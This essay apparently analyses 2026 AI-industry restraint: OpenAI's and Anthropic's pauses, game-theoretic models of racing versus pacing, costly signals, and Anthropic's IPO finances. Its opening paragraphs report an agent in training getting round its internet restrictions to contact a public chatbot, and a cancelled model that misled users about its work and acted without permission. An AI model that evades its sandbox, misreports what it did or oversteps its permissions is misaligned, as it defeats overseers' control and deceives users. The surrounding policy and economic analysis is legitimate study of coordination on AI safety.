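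OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. This time the company paused all training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The pause did not cover its less capable models. In October OpenAI said it had resumed training, without internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

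Most of this pause also has an obvious business explanation, because any company would want to close a security hole that its models might use to attack someone. But OpenAI also said that it would not resume training the affected model, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour. That decision is harder to explain by business interest, because a company that cared only about money would have been more tempted to fix the hole and continue the run.

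In the same month, OpenAI cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It sometimes misled users about what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI gave up a product, but GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for later versions. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Altman called the decision part of the "normal course" of business because the model would not have been good for users. That explanation may be honest, but it makes the cancellation a weak signal of caution.

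Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by releasing no new top models until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The announcement does not prove that Anthropic ignored a signal, since OpenAI had not asked for anything in return and the suggestion came from a blogger.

OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026 is even weaker evidence. Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026) reports that Altman called it an "ill-advised moment" for a share sale because OpenAI had so much safety work to do. It also reports that the finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told employees in August that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, and that the $122 billion it raised in March gave it flexibility. OpenAI therefore gave up little more than the option of an earlier sale. The delay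 is not itself restraint, since it did not require OpenAI to cut training, but it could make restraint easier by keeping public shareholders away for longer.

Anthropic's delay in November was different because no incident forced it. The company postponed the start of pre-training for its next leading model from November to January, by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data. Dario Amodei said the company wanted to better protect its models from theft and improve their alignment. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

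Amodei argued that a six-week delay is substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If the gap is three months, the delay uses up half of it. But smaller-scale research continued, and he acknowledged that it would make up for part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He also said Anthropic would extend the delay if its safety work was not good enough by January.

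The delay has possible business explanations too. Better security protects Anthropic's most valuable property from theft, as well as protecting the public. The company had released new models only three weeks earlier and had raised about $81 billion in a share sale on 19 November, so it could wait without much harm to its business. Outsiders also can't easily check whether the run would have been ready to start in November. Still, companies are less likely to delay a major run when no incident has prompted them to, which makes this delay the most informative of the year's unilateral acts.

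Anthropic also began to try out a 14-day wait before it uses newly trained models to help build more capable ones. Safety and security work with the new model can continue during the wait. Waiting two weeks per model slows research little today, and a careful company might use the time for testing anyway. If AI systems did most of the research, each day without the newest model would mean more lost progress. The trial is much milder than the legislation Amodei proposes for everyone, which starts with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

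In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents such steps as part of a longer record, writing that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts this only in part. He writes that Anthropic sometimes makes a sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes faces circumstances that force its decision in ways outsiders can't see. A rival that wants to learn from Anthropic's record has to tell these cases apart.

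The desire to avoid a harsher crackdown, a business motive, could explain almost everything the companies did after the summer. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety ahead of growth might be the industry's only way to avoid one. If so, even a purely commercial company would have had a good reason to pause, and the situation would be closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top one. A foreign rival may be even more suspicious. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) questioned Anthropic's June appeal for a slowdown because the company had reportedly filed for its share sale only days earlier.

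### Sacks's challenge

On 12 September, after Amodei and Altman had called for a slower pace, David Sacks told them to "go ahead". Sacks chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and used to be the White House's AI adviser. In his view, OpenAI and Anthropic together are the frontier, so they can slow it without government permission, a change in competition law, or evaluators to police companies further behind.

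Sacks also thought that slowing down was in the AI companies' interest, because they could face enormous liability if their products enabled a serious cyberattack and customers were already punishing unpredictable models. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he concludes that a slowdown would earn the companies goodwill, while a refusal would reveal "just another bid for regulatory capture" (an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour) or an election-season stunt.

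Sacks is right that companies can do a lot on their own. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, so Anthropic's six-week delay uses only about an eighth to a quarter of it. A company that says disaster is close but never accepts even a few weeks' delay deserves less trust.

But his test of sincerity conflicts with his claim that slowing down is good business. If slowing down is good business, a purely commercial company would also do it, so it would not prove that a company was sincere. If it is bad for business, a sincere company may refuse because it doubts that its rivals will slow down too. The developer with L = 50 and a trust of 0.25 races for this reason, even though it would prefer joint restraint to any other outcome.

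The companies can also reply that they had started before Sacks wrote. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reports that when OpenAI announced its August pause, Altman said the whole field would have to coordinate but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". OpenAI had also promised to work with other laboratories on voluntary standards "with or without government support".

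Their best reply is that one company's decision to hold back does not bind another. If OpenAI and Anthropic really are the only two at the frontier, each is the other's biggest reason to race. Sacks partly concedes this when he says the easiest way not to build superintelligence is for the two companies to agree not to. That would be a restraint agreement, with the usual problems of trust and enforcement, and possibly legal ones.

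The companies also have to watch the competitors behind them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* described Meta as speeding up in August while OpenAI slowed down. Amodei wrote in September that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over Chinese projects, those projects will pull ahead. A short pause can fit within that lead, but years of slower development would use it up unless the competitors behind also slowed down.

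Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that he welcomed the pauses as a first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". A company that cannot predict when its rival's pause will end has little basis for planning its own restraint.

### How a leader can show that it will not exploit its lead

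An agreement to slow down can preserve the leading company's advantage, so its competitors need to know how it will use that advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a similar problem for the United States: how it could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper uses "restraint" to mean not exploiting a lead, whereas a restraint agreement between developers is about slowing down. The leading company would similarly have to convince its competitors that it would not pull away once they slowed down.

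They divide costly signals into four kinds, according to when the sender pays and whether the payment depends on what it does later:

| Signal | When the sender pays | Example among AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Abandoning a training run |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Paying for extra monitoring as long as a model is in use |
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | A public promise that would damage its reputation if broken |
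| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | A deposit that it loses by defecting |

Patell and Guest find that sunk and instalment costs are poor ways to tell a restrained state from an aggressive one. Both want to avoid a preventive attack while they build powerful AI, but the aggressive state also expects to dominate its rivals afterwards. It therefore gains more from looking harmless and will accept at least as large a cost to do so. The constructed example gives the opposite result because the cautious developer cares much more about a shared disaster, and so gains more from joint restraint than the commercial developer gains from deception. Sunk costs are therefore more promising as signals between companies that fear an accident than between states that fear conquest.

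They are still an unreliable guide to what a leader will do later. Patell and Guest describe one difficulty, the power shift problem, in which a loss that matters today may look trivial once powerful AI has raised the gains from breaking a promise. In the constructed example, a developer that races alone earns 14. If that rose above 18, even a developer with L = 50 would race against a restrained rival. Its fear of disaster would be unchanged, so even perfect evidence of that fear would no longer be enough to reassure anyone.

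Promises meant to bind a leader have a similar weakness. They work only if the leader would lose more in reputation than it would gain by cheating, and a dominant state may no longer care much what others think of it. A dominant company would still need customers and face courts, so its reputation might restrain it for longer.

A deposit is more promising because it changes the leader's incentives directly. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could place assets in escrow with a third party, which would return them only if the state kept its promise. They note that such arrangements have little precedent between states, but companies already use escrow in business deals, and courts can enforce the terms. In the constructed example, a commercial developer with L = 10 gets 10 by holding back and 12.4 by racing alone, so any deposit above 2.4 would be enough to stop it from racing. With a deposit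 of 4.4, for instance, racing alone would leave it with only 8. The right amount is hard to choose because the deposit must be set before anyone knows how much a lead will be worth.

The most ambitious option is a "foreclosure guarantee", which makes exploitation impossible instead of only discouraging it. A leader could try to build models that refuse to help with exploitation. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and rivals would also need to know that the leader was not hiding another powerful model.

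A leader's motives can also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. New people can take over, and the same people may want different things once they have more power. A company can replace its chief executive or come under pressure from new shareholders, so a costly pause one year is weaker evidence of its motives the next. Patell and Guest recommend continued diplomatic contact partly because it gives rivals fresh evidence about a leader's aims.

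They are more hopeful when rivals are uncertain, which is usually the case. A state that is unsure whether the leader will ever gain a decisive advantage, or would abuse one, does not need complete reassurance. Several imperfect measures together may be enough to keep it from attacking.

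## Can an agreement hold when nobody enforces it?

A company that trusts its rival's motives today still needs a reason to expect restraint next year. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard. Part of the answer is that without a court or regulator, rivals have to enforce an agreement themselves, mainly by threatening to start racing again.

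### The threat of a return to racing

The simplest such threat is the grim strategy, in which a developer holds back until the other side defects, then races forever. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, shows that this strategy can sustain cooperation in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. It works only if the players care enough about the future.

Let T be a developer's payoff from racing alone, R its payoff from joint restraint, P its payoff from joint racing and δ its discount factor. If both developers hold back forever, each gets R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A defector gets T once and P in every later period, which adds up to T + δP/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good if

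R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the constructed example, a developer with no concern for safety has payoffs of 14, 10 and 6, so the threshold is 4/8, or 0.5. In a single round, this developer would always race. If the game repeats, it can keep an agreement as long as it values a payoff next period at least half as much as the same payoff today.

A developer that assigns a loss of L = 20 to a disaster has payoffs of 10.8, 10 and 2. Racing still has the higher payoff in a single round, 10.8 against 10, but the threshold is only 0.8/8.8, or about 0.09. Fear of disaster reduces the one-time gain from cheating from 4 to 0.8 and doubles the loss from each later period of joint racing from 4 to 8. So even a concern too weak to change a developer's choice in a single round can make an agreement much easier to keep.

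Slow detection, by contrast, makes the agreement harder to sustain. If the rival needs k periods to notice and respond, the defector collects T in each of those k periods, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) derives the same rule for two firms that keep prices high without an explicit agreement but can change them only every few periods. The table shows the lowest discount factor at which the constructed agreement holds.

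| Loss assigned to a disaster | Rival responds after one period | Rival responds after four periods |
|---|---|---|
| L = 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| L = 10 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| L = 20 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

Even 0.84 is not very demanding. If a period is three months, a payoff a year away must be worth at least half as much as one today, and a company that discounts the future at 20 percent a year easily meets that requirement. Ordinary impatience is therefore unlikely to ruin an agreement between two developers. The larger dangers are that their relationship will not last or that the threatened punishment will not hurt a developer that breaks the agreement.

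The formula assumes that each period of racing brings the same expected loss from disaster and that the game then continues. If a disaster instead put both developers out of business, they would also lose their later earnings. With the same probabilities of disaster, this lowers the threshold for a developer with L = 0 from 0.5 to about 0.42, because a disaster would probably end joint racing before long.

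Risk can also build up over the whole race, as in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. In that experiment, the round payoffs alone would give a discount-factor threshold of (2.4 − 1)/(2.4 − 2), or 3.5, but a discount factor cannot exceed 1. A threat to return to unsafe development therefore deters nobody unless the players also count the accumulated risk.

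### Decisive leads and known endings

A defector has little to fear from renewed racing if its head start has already decided the race. Suppose two developers have an agreement, with L = 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, and one period of secret racing gives a defector some chance of a permanent lead. If the lead would earn it 14 in every later period, the agreement holds as long as that chance is below 44 percent. If the lead would earn it 40 per period, the chance must be below about 10 percent.

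Ivaldi and colleagues find a similar effect in markets where one firm may make an innovation that drives out the other. If the chance of this is ρ in each period, the minimum patience needed to sustain collusion rises from 0.5 to 0.5/(1 − ρ), so no amount of patience is enough once ρ reaches one half. In their model, cheating on price does not change the chance of innovation. Among AI developers, cheating means doing the research that might produce the breakthrough, so the temptation to cheat is greater.

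*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this reasoning to its limit by comparing a race to artificial general intelligence with a nuclear standoff. A nuclear power that strikes first succeeds with probability π and otherwise loses D in a destructive war. If attacking also brings a loss of I whatever the outcome, striking is worthwhile only when the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, so the prize must be larger if the war would be more destructive. In the paper's AI race, the loser cannot strike back, and a player cannot make catastrophe less likely by waiting. D therefore drops out of the calculation, and even an enormous fear of disaster does not delay deployment.

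That result depends heavily on the assumption that waiting is useless. In the constructed example, holding back removes a fifth of the risk even if the rival races.

Players' beliefs about the prize matter as much as its true size. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express quotes President Trump's remark "Whoever wins AI, wins" and points out that a prize that large leaves the least room for a rational agreement in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

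Faster research makes a decisive lead more plausible. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, Amodei argues that using AI to build better AI has begun to shorten the time between generations of models. A company that hides its progress for three months can then build a larger lead in that time than it could before.

A known final date also undermines the threat. In the last period, both players defect because defection can no longer be punished later. Since they will defect then regardless, they have nothing to lose by defecting in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period. The lecture text *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* uses this argument, called backward induction, to show that both players defect in every period.

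An AI agreement with a fixed expiry date would have the same problem, unless the companies expected to deal with one another afterwards. They could instead let it run until a safety condition is met, so that nobody knows which period will be the last. A 20 percent chance of ending after each period multiplies the discount factor by 0.8, which would still leave it well above 0.5 for two patient developers with L = 0. An expected breakthrough is harder to handle, because a company that thinks it knows when AI will take over research has a final date in mind, whatever the agreement's terms.

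### More companies, unequal companies and false alarms

With n identical firms, Ivaldi and colleagues find a threshold of 1 − 1/n. It is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.83 for six, the number of companies that signed the Accord. Each firm gets only a share of the profit from cooperation, while one that undercuts the others briefly takes the whole market. The exact figures don't carry over to AI, where a company that secretly trains a better model does not win every customer at once, but each company in a larger group still has more rivals to overtake.

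Differences between companies can matter even more than their number. A firm with lower costs than its rival is harder to discipline because it would do reasonably well in a price war. Similarly, a developer that expects to win the race has less reason to fear a return to racing.

Stafford and Trager (2022) examine a pact in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being first are high, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. Sharing discoveries can work where a payment would fail, because it keeps the laggard strong enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise.

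The discussion so far has assumed that rivals eventually learn for certain whether someone cheated. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, study cartels that lack this certainty because demand is unpredictable. Ivaldi and colleagues present a simplified version, in which a firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether demand has collapsed or a rival has secretly cut its price. If the firms never punished bad sales, each would cheat and blame weak demand. They therefore start a price war after bad sales, continue it just long enough to make cheating unprofitable, and then return to high prices. In this equilibrium nobody cheats, so only a collapse in demand ever sets off a price war. The firms still have to fight it, because otherwise the threat would no longer deter cheating.

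AI developers would face the same ambiguity when a rival released a surprisingly strong model. The rival might have broken the agreement or found a better algorithm within the rules. Suppose two developers with L = 0 and a discount factor of 0.9 always notice real cheating but sometimes raise a false alarm.

| Chance of a false alarm per period | Shortest race that deters cheating | Share of the agreement's benefit that survives |
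|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 periods | 100% |
| 10% | 2 periods | 85% |
| 30% | 4 periods | 52% |
| Above 44% | None is long enough | 0% |

A temporary punishment is therefore possible, and it is less wasteful than racing forever after one mistake. But it works better for agreements on prices than for agreements on AI, because firms can restore the old price after a price war. Developers that have raced for two periods return to the agreement with more capable models, and they have run an additional risk of disaster in the meantime.

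### A model of racing and pacing

In the repeated game, developers have only two speeds and start every period in the same position. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which Fudenberg and Koh published in September 2026, removes both simplifications. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop their capabilities, from 0 to a maximum speed of 1. A safety threshold, the level of capability that existing safety work can handle, rises at a fixed rate g. Because g is less than 1, the capabilities of a firm at full speed grow faster than the threshold.

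There is no risk while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits for good. The rate at which disaster arrives, called the hazard, increases as that firm moves further past the threshold.

Each firm's profit at a given moment is e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. The parameter α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β measures how much it loses from its rival's. Firms discount future profits at a rate r.

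Fudenberg and Koh compare a racing profile, in which both firms always develop at full speed, with a pacing profile. Under the pacing profile, equally capable firms race until they reach the safety threshold, then advance at speed g, the same speed as the threshold. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. If they are very far above it, they race, because waiting would not be worthwhile. A firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader may wait for the other firm, race for a while before waiting, or never wait, whichever is most profitable.

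The results depend on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give endless racing the same value as it has under the actual, changing risk. In the equilibria considered here, firms respond only to current capabilities and the current state of safety, so they don't punish each other for past actions.

| Effective hazard | Which profiles are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
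| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

Racing adds 1 − g to each firm's speed. When both firms race, each gains α from its own extra progress but loses β from its rival's, so each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). Joint pacing becomes more profitable for both than joint racing once the hazard outweighs this extra growth.

In this model, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, restraint is an equilibrium if both firms prefer joint restraint to joint racing. Each firm sees its rival's speed and can respond at once, so a defector never gets to race alone. The repeated-game condition gives the same result as the detection lag approaches zero, since even an impatient developer will then keep an agreement that it prefers to joint racing.

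But racing is still an equilibrium at that point. A firm that slows down alone gives up α and still loses β, because its rival keeps going. It therefore needs a stronger reason to slow down, so racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α. Between the two cutoffs, the firms face the same difficulty as in an assurance game.

As an invented example, let α = 0.6, β = 0.4 and g = 0.5, with time in years. A year of full-speed development then raises a firm's own profits by 82 percent and cuts its rival's by a third. The cutoffs are 0.10 and 0.30, equivalent to yearly chances of disaster of about 10 and 26 percent. Firms that care only about profit could not keep pacing if the yearly risk were below about 10 percent, although most people would consider even a 5 percent yearly risk of catastrophe intolerable.

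Fudenberg and Koh also give an example in which one firm has a small lead and the hazard lies between the cutoffs. If the follower will pace after catching up, the leader slows down and waits for it. If the follower will race whatever happens, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down until the follower catches up, and 0.3448 by racing immediately. The leader therefore races, although it gains only about 1.5 percent by doing so. A leader that paces also gives up its lead, which may be the hardest part for a real company to accept.

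The most profitable form of cooperation is not always the safest. Fudenberg and Koh show that when firms can respond to past behaviour, both can sometimes earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. Two companies could therefore keep their agreement and still endanger everyone else.

### What faster safety progress can do

When g is higher, firms that stay at the safety threshold can advance faster, so they give up less by pacing. Racing firms also move away from the threshold more slowly, which makes racing less dangerous. This weakens the reason to pace, but under the paper's assumptions it never outweighs the first effect. Greater patience also favours pacing when risk grows with distance from the threshold, because patient firms care more about the higher risks that come later in a race.

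The next table keeps α and β as before and assumes a constant hazard of 0.15 whenever a firm is above the threshold.

| Speed of safety progress, g | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Equilibria at a hazard of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.48 | Racing only |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.7 | 0.06 | 0.18 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.12 | Pacing only |

Raising g from 0.2 to 0.5 makes an agreement possible. Raising it to 0.7 makes pacing more attractive, but two firms that expect each other to race will still race. Better safety research alone cannot change those expectations, so firms in this middle range still need some way to coordinate. Only a very large improvement stops mutual racing from being an equilibrium, and that result depends on firms being able to see each other's progress.

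### Hidden progress

In another version of the model, each firm sees its rival's capabilities only when the rival deploys them, after a fixed lag. A firm can then secretly speed up from g to full speed, 1, and gain a lead equal to the lag multiplied by 1 − g. Its rival starts racing when it finds out, but cannot close the gap while both are at full speed.

Pacing fails at any lag if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, pacing holds only up to a maximum lag. With the invented values above, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 0.3 a year, the maximum lag is as follows.

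| Constant hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 0.11 | 3 months |
| 0.12 | 6 months |
| 0.15 | 15 months |
| 0.20 | 35 months |

An agreement that is barely worthwhile therefore needs quick detection, while a clearly worthwhile one can last through months of secrecy. If everything in the example happened three times as fast, each of these lags would be a third as long. Joint racing remains an equilibrium at any lag and any level of risk. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through an embedded evaluator.

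This version assumes that only deployed models create risk, but an unreleased prototype was involved in the Hugging Face breach. If a secret project can cause a disaster before it earns anything, a company that cheats faces the danger sooner, which should make cheating somewhat less attractive than this version implies.

Faster detection can also backfire. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms decide when to stop development for good, and each fears that its rival is a type that will never stop. They can coordinate by both stopping at the same time, or by one stopping first and trusting a willing rival to follow when it finds out. Faster detection helps the firm that stops first, because its rival follows sooner. But it also means that a firm loses less by ignoring a common stopping date and waiting for proof that the other has stopped.

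In one of the paper's examples, each firm sees only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. The firms can stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, and a firm is better off stopping first if news takes less than about 0.56 units. If the average lag is between those values, every equilibrium ends in disaster, so a moderate improvement in monitoring could leave the firms worse off than no improvement.

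The result applies to decisions a company cannot reverse. A developer that can resume training within weeks risks much less by stopping on the agreed date, so it has less reason to wait for proof. The example also assumes extreme distrust. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster detection generally helps when firms trust each other more.

### How far the model's assumptions matter

Restraint is harder when there are more than two firms, as there are in real AI development. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger depends on whichever firm is furthest ahead, and with more firms it is more likely that at least one will race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds that if a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they spend more of it on speed and less on safety. Good monitoring would limit the damage, since *Racing to Ruin* finds that its upper limit on how far firms go still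 applies to larger groups if everyone sees immediately when a firm stops.

The assumption that a disaster costs a firm only its profits has the opposite effect. With the invented values above and a hazard of 0.05 a year, firms that care only about profit both race. If each also counted a disaster as a further loss worth about 12 years of its current profit, joint pacing would be better for both. That further loss would have to grow as the firms became more profitable, or they would again be tempted to race.

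However, more fear does not guarantee restraint. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds that firms may keep racing even when they expect that reaching their goal will leave them worse off, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

The model takes safety progress, g, as given, but g also depends on what the firms do. Racing companies may move researchers and computing power away from safety, which lowers g and makes pacing harder to restore. Companies that pace can move resources the other way. Letting firms choose their safety effort in the model would therefore tend to reinforce whichever pattern they were already in, racing or pacing. Each company would also be tempted to leave shared safety research to its rival. But UChicago News reports that a company that can credibly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly may lead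 its competitors to slow down too.

Finally, the firms in the model know where the safety threshold is and how quickly risk rises beyond it. Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, finds that treaties can easily keep countries below the threshold for a climate catastrophe if they know exactly where it is and avoiding the catastrophe is worth much more than it costs. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not change this result, but uncertainty about where the threshold is typically makes cooperation collapse.

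AI developers are much closer to the uncertain case, which makes restraint harder than the model suggests. They disagree about which capabilities are dangerous, so one company's careful pace can look like racing to another. They could agree to stop at a particular test result, following Schelling's advice to base a bargain on something the parties can observe. That would give them a common limit, but if it were too high, a disaster could still happen with every developer respecting it.

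## Does restraint also serve profit, and does competition law allow it?

A limit would cost developers money even if they all trusted it, and an agreement to respect it might be illegal. The cost is easiest to see at Anthropic, which had to describe its finances and risks to investors before it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026.

### What holding back costs

TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. Anthropic wrote in a draft of its prospectus that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is "inherent to remaining at the frontier", according to Wang and Soni (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. OpenAI told investors that its growth had sped up after the launch of GPT-6 Astra,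 according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

The 80 percent figure overstates what a delay would cost. When a new model appears, many customers switch to it from the old one, but they would have kept paying for the old one unless a rival offered something better. A company that depends on new models would therefore lose much more revenue by holding back alone than by holding back together with its rivals. A joint slowdown would still slow the companies' growth, because new abilities attract new customers and new uses.

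Anthropic needs that growth to pay for what it has already ordered. By November it had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). About $70 billion of this falls due within 12 months. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, which would not quite cover those payments even before salaries. Spread evenly over ten years, the full commitment would come to about $90 billion a year, a third more than Anthropic's current annualized revenue.

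Anthropic must pay much of this money whether or not it uses the computers, while many of its customers can stop spending at any time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning to investors that slower growth could therefore leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default.

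Fixed commitments do not in themselves make racing more profitable relative to holding back, because a company owes the money either way. Suppose each developer in the constructed example must pay 5 whatever it does. Its earnings then fall from 10 to 5 if both hold back, from 14 to 9 if it races alone, from 6 to 1 if both race, and from 2 to −3 if it holds back alone. The differences between the choices stay the same, but a developer that holds back alone now loses money and may go out of business if it cannot borrow. Heavy commitments therefore make it much more dangerous to hold back first, even though joint restraint is still profitable.

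Anthropic could afford a pause of a few months. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and then raised another $107 billion from the share sale and a private placement. Together these would cover the coming year's commitments more than three times over. It could also use computers reserved for training to serve existing customers. A slowdown lasting several years would be harder to reconcile with contracts that assume growth.

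Public shareholders could not vote to end a pause, because the seven founders control 50.1 percent of the vote and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. Investors can still sell, and a falling share price would make it more expensive to raise money and reduce the wealth of employees who own shares, presumably including some who signed the July statement. So far Amodei's calls for a slower pace have not put investors off. The shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on their first day, which could mean that buyers accept a slowdown or that they don't expect one.

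Anthropic's warnings to investors give some support to both readings. The company said that its models might improve more slowly than those of rivals that take fewer safety measures, as TechCentral.ie reports. It also warned that it might have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not limit the pace of frontier development on its own. In his reading, it would accept embedded evaluators (independent outside assessors with access like an employee's) regardless of what others did, but expected the other measures to apply to the whole industry. He also concluded that using AI to build better AI is the core of its business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its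 rivals if this fails. The six-week training delay in November was somewhat more restraint than his reading suggested.

Such warnings also limit Anthropic's liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes, according to John Coffee, a securities lawyer at Columbia Law School cited in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*. By the same logic, investors who bought shares after reading that safety might slow growth would have a weaker case if they sued over a pause.

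### How caution can pay

A company that cares only about money still has reasons to want its rivals to be careful, because a disaster at one AI developer could hurt the others' business. Anthropic told investors that an incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses", even if Anthropic's own models were not at fault (quoted in Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*).

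Courts and prosecutors also put pressure on developers. A coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm, as Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. On 3 December the Justice Department announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge the compliance programmes of businesses that build or use AI. The department emphasised limits on what automated systems may do, continuous monitoring and independent testing, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). These pressures give companies more reason to improve safeguards than to slow development, because a company can monitor its models closely and satisfy a prosecutor while still training the next one as fast as possible.

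Customers also reward some kinds of caution. Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). But Wang and Soni report that Anthropic told investors both that the market would reward trustworthy AI and that the returns on its safety spending were unclear. Customers pay more for Claude, but they may be paying for its abilities rather than its safety. At Vercel, a platform that sends requests to many models, open models handled more than half of the text in August, yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the money.

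Amodei stresses the recruitment part of the argument most. He calls it the "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

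This is a chief executive's recollection of his own company's influence, so it is weak evidence of how often the effect occurs. In at least one visible case, Altman said that OpenAI would take in embedded evaluators after Amodei announced that Anthropic would, as Business Today reports. But an evaluator does not by itself put a company behind its rivals. If Anthropic delays a model, a competitor that does not copy the delay gains customers, and may gain recruits who want to work on the most capable systems. The race to the top should therefore spread precautions more easily when they do not put a company at a competitive disadvantage.

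Amodei also acknowledges that the strategy works best for a leading company, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A company can always tell itself that it must race now to have more influence later.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The least flattering way restraint can be profitable is through rules that burden smaller competitors. The economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), described the pattern in a 1983 article about "bootleggers and Baptists". Some American states used to ban selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists publicly supported the bans on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the legal shops were closed. Politicians could please both groups while repeating only the Baptists' arguments.

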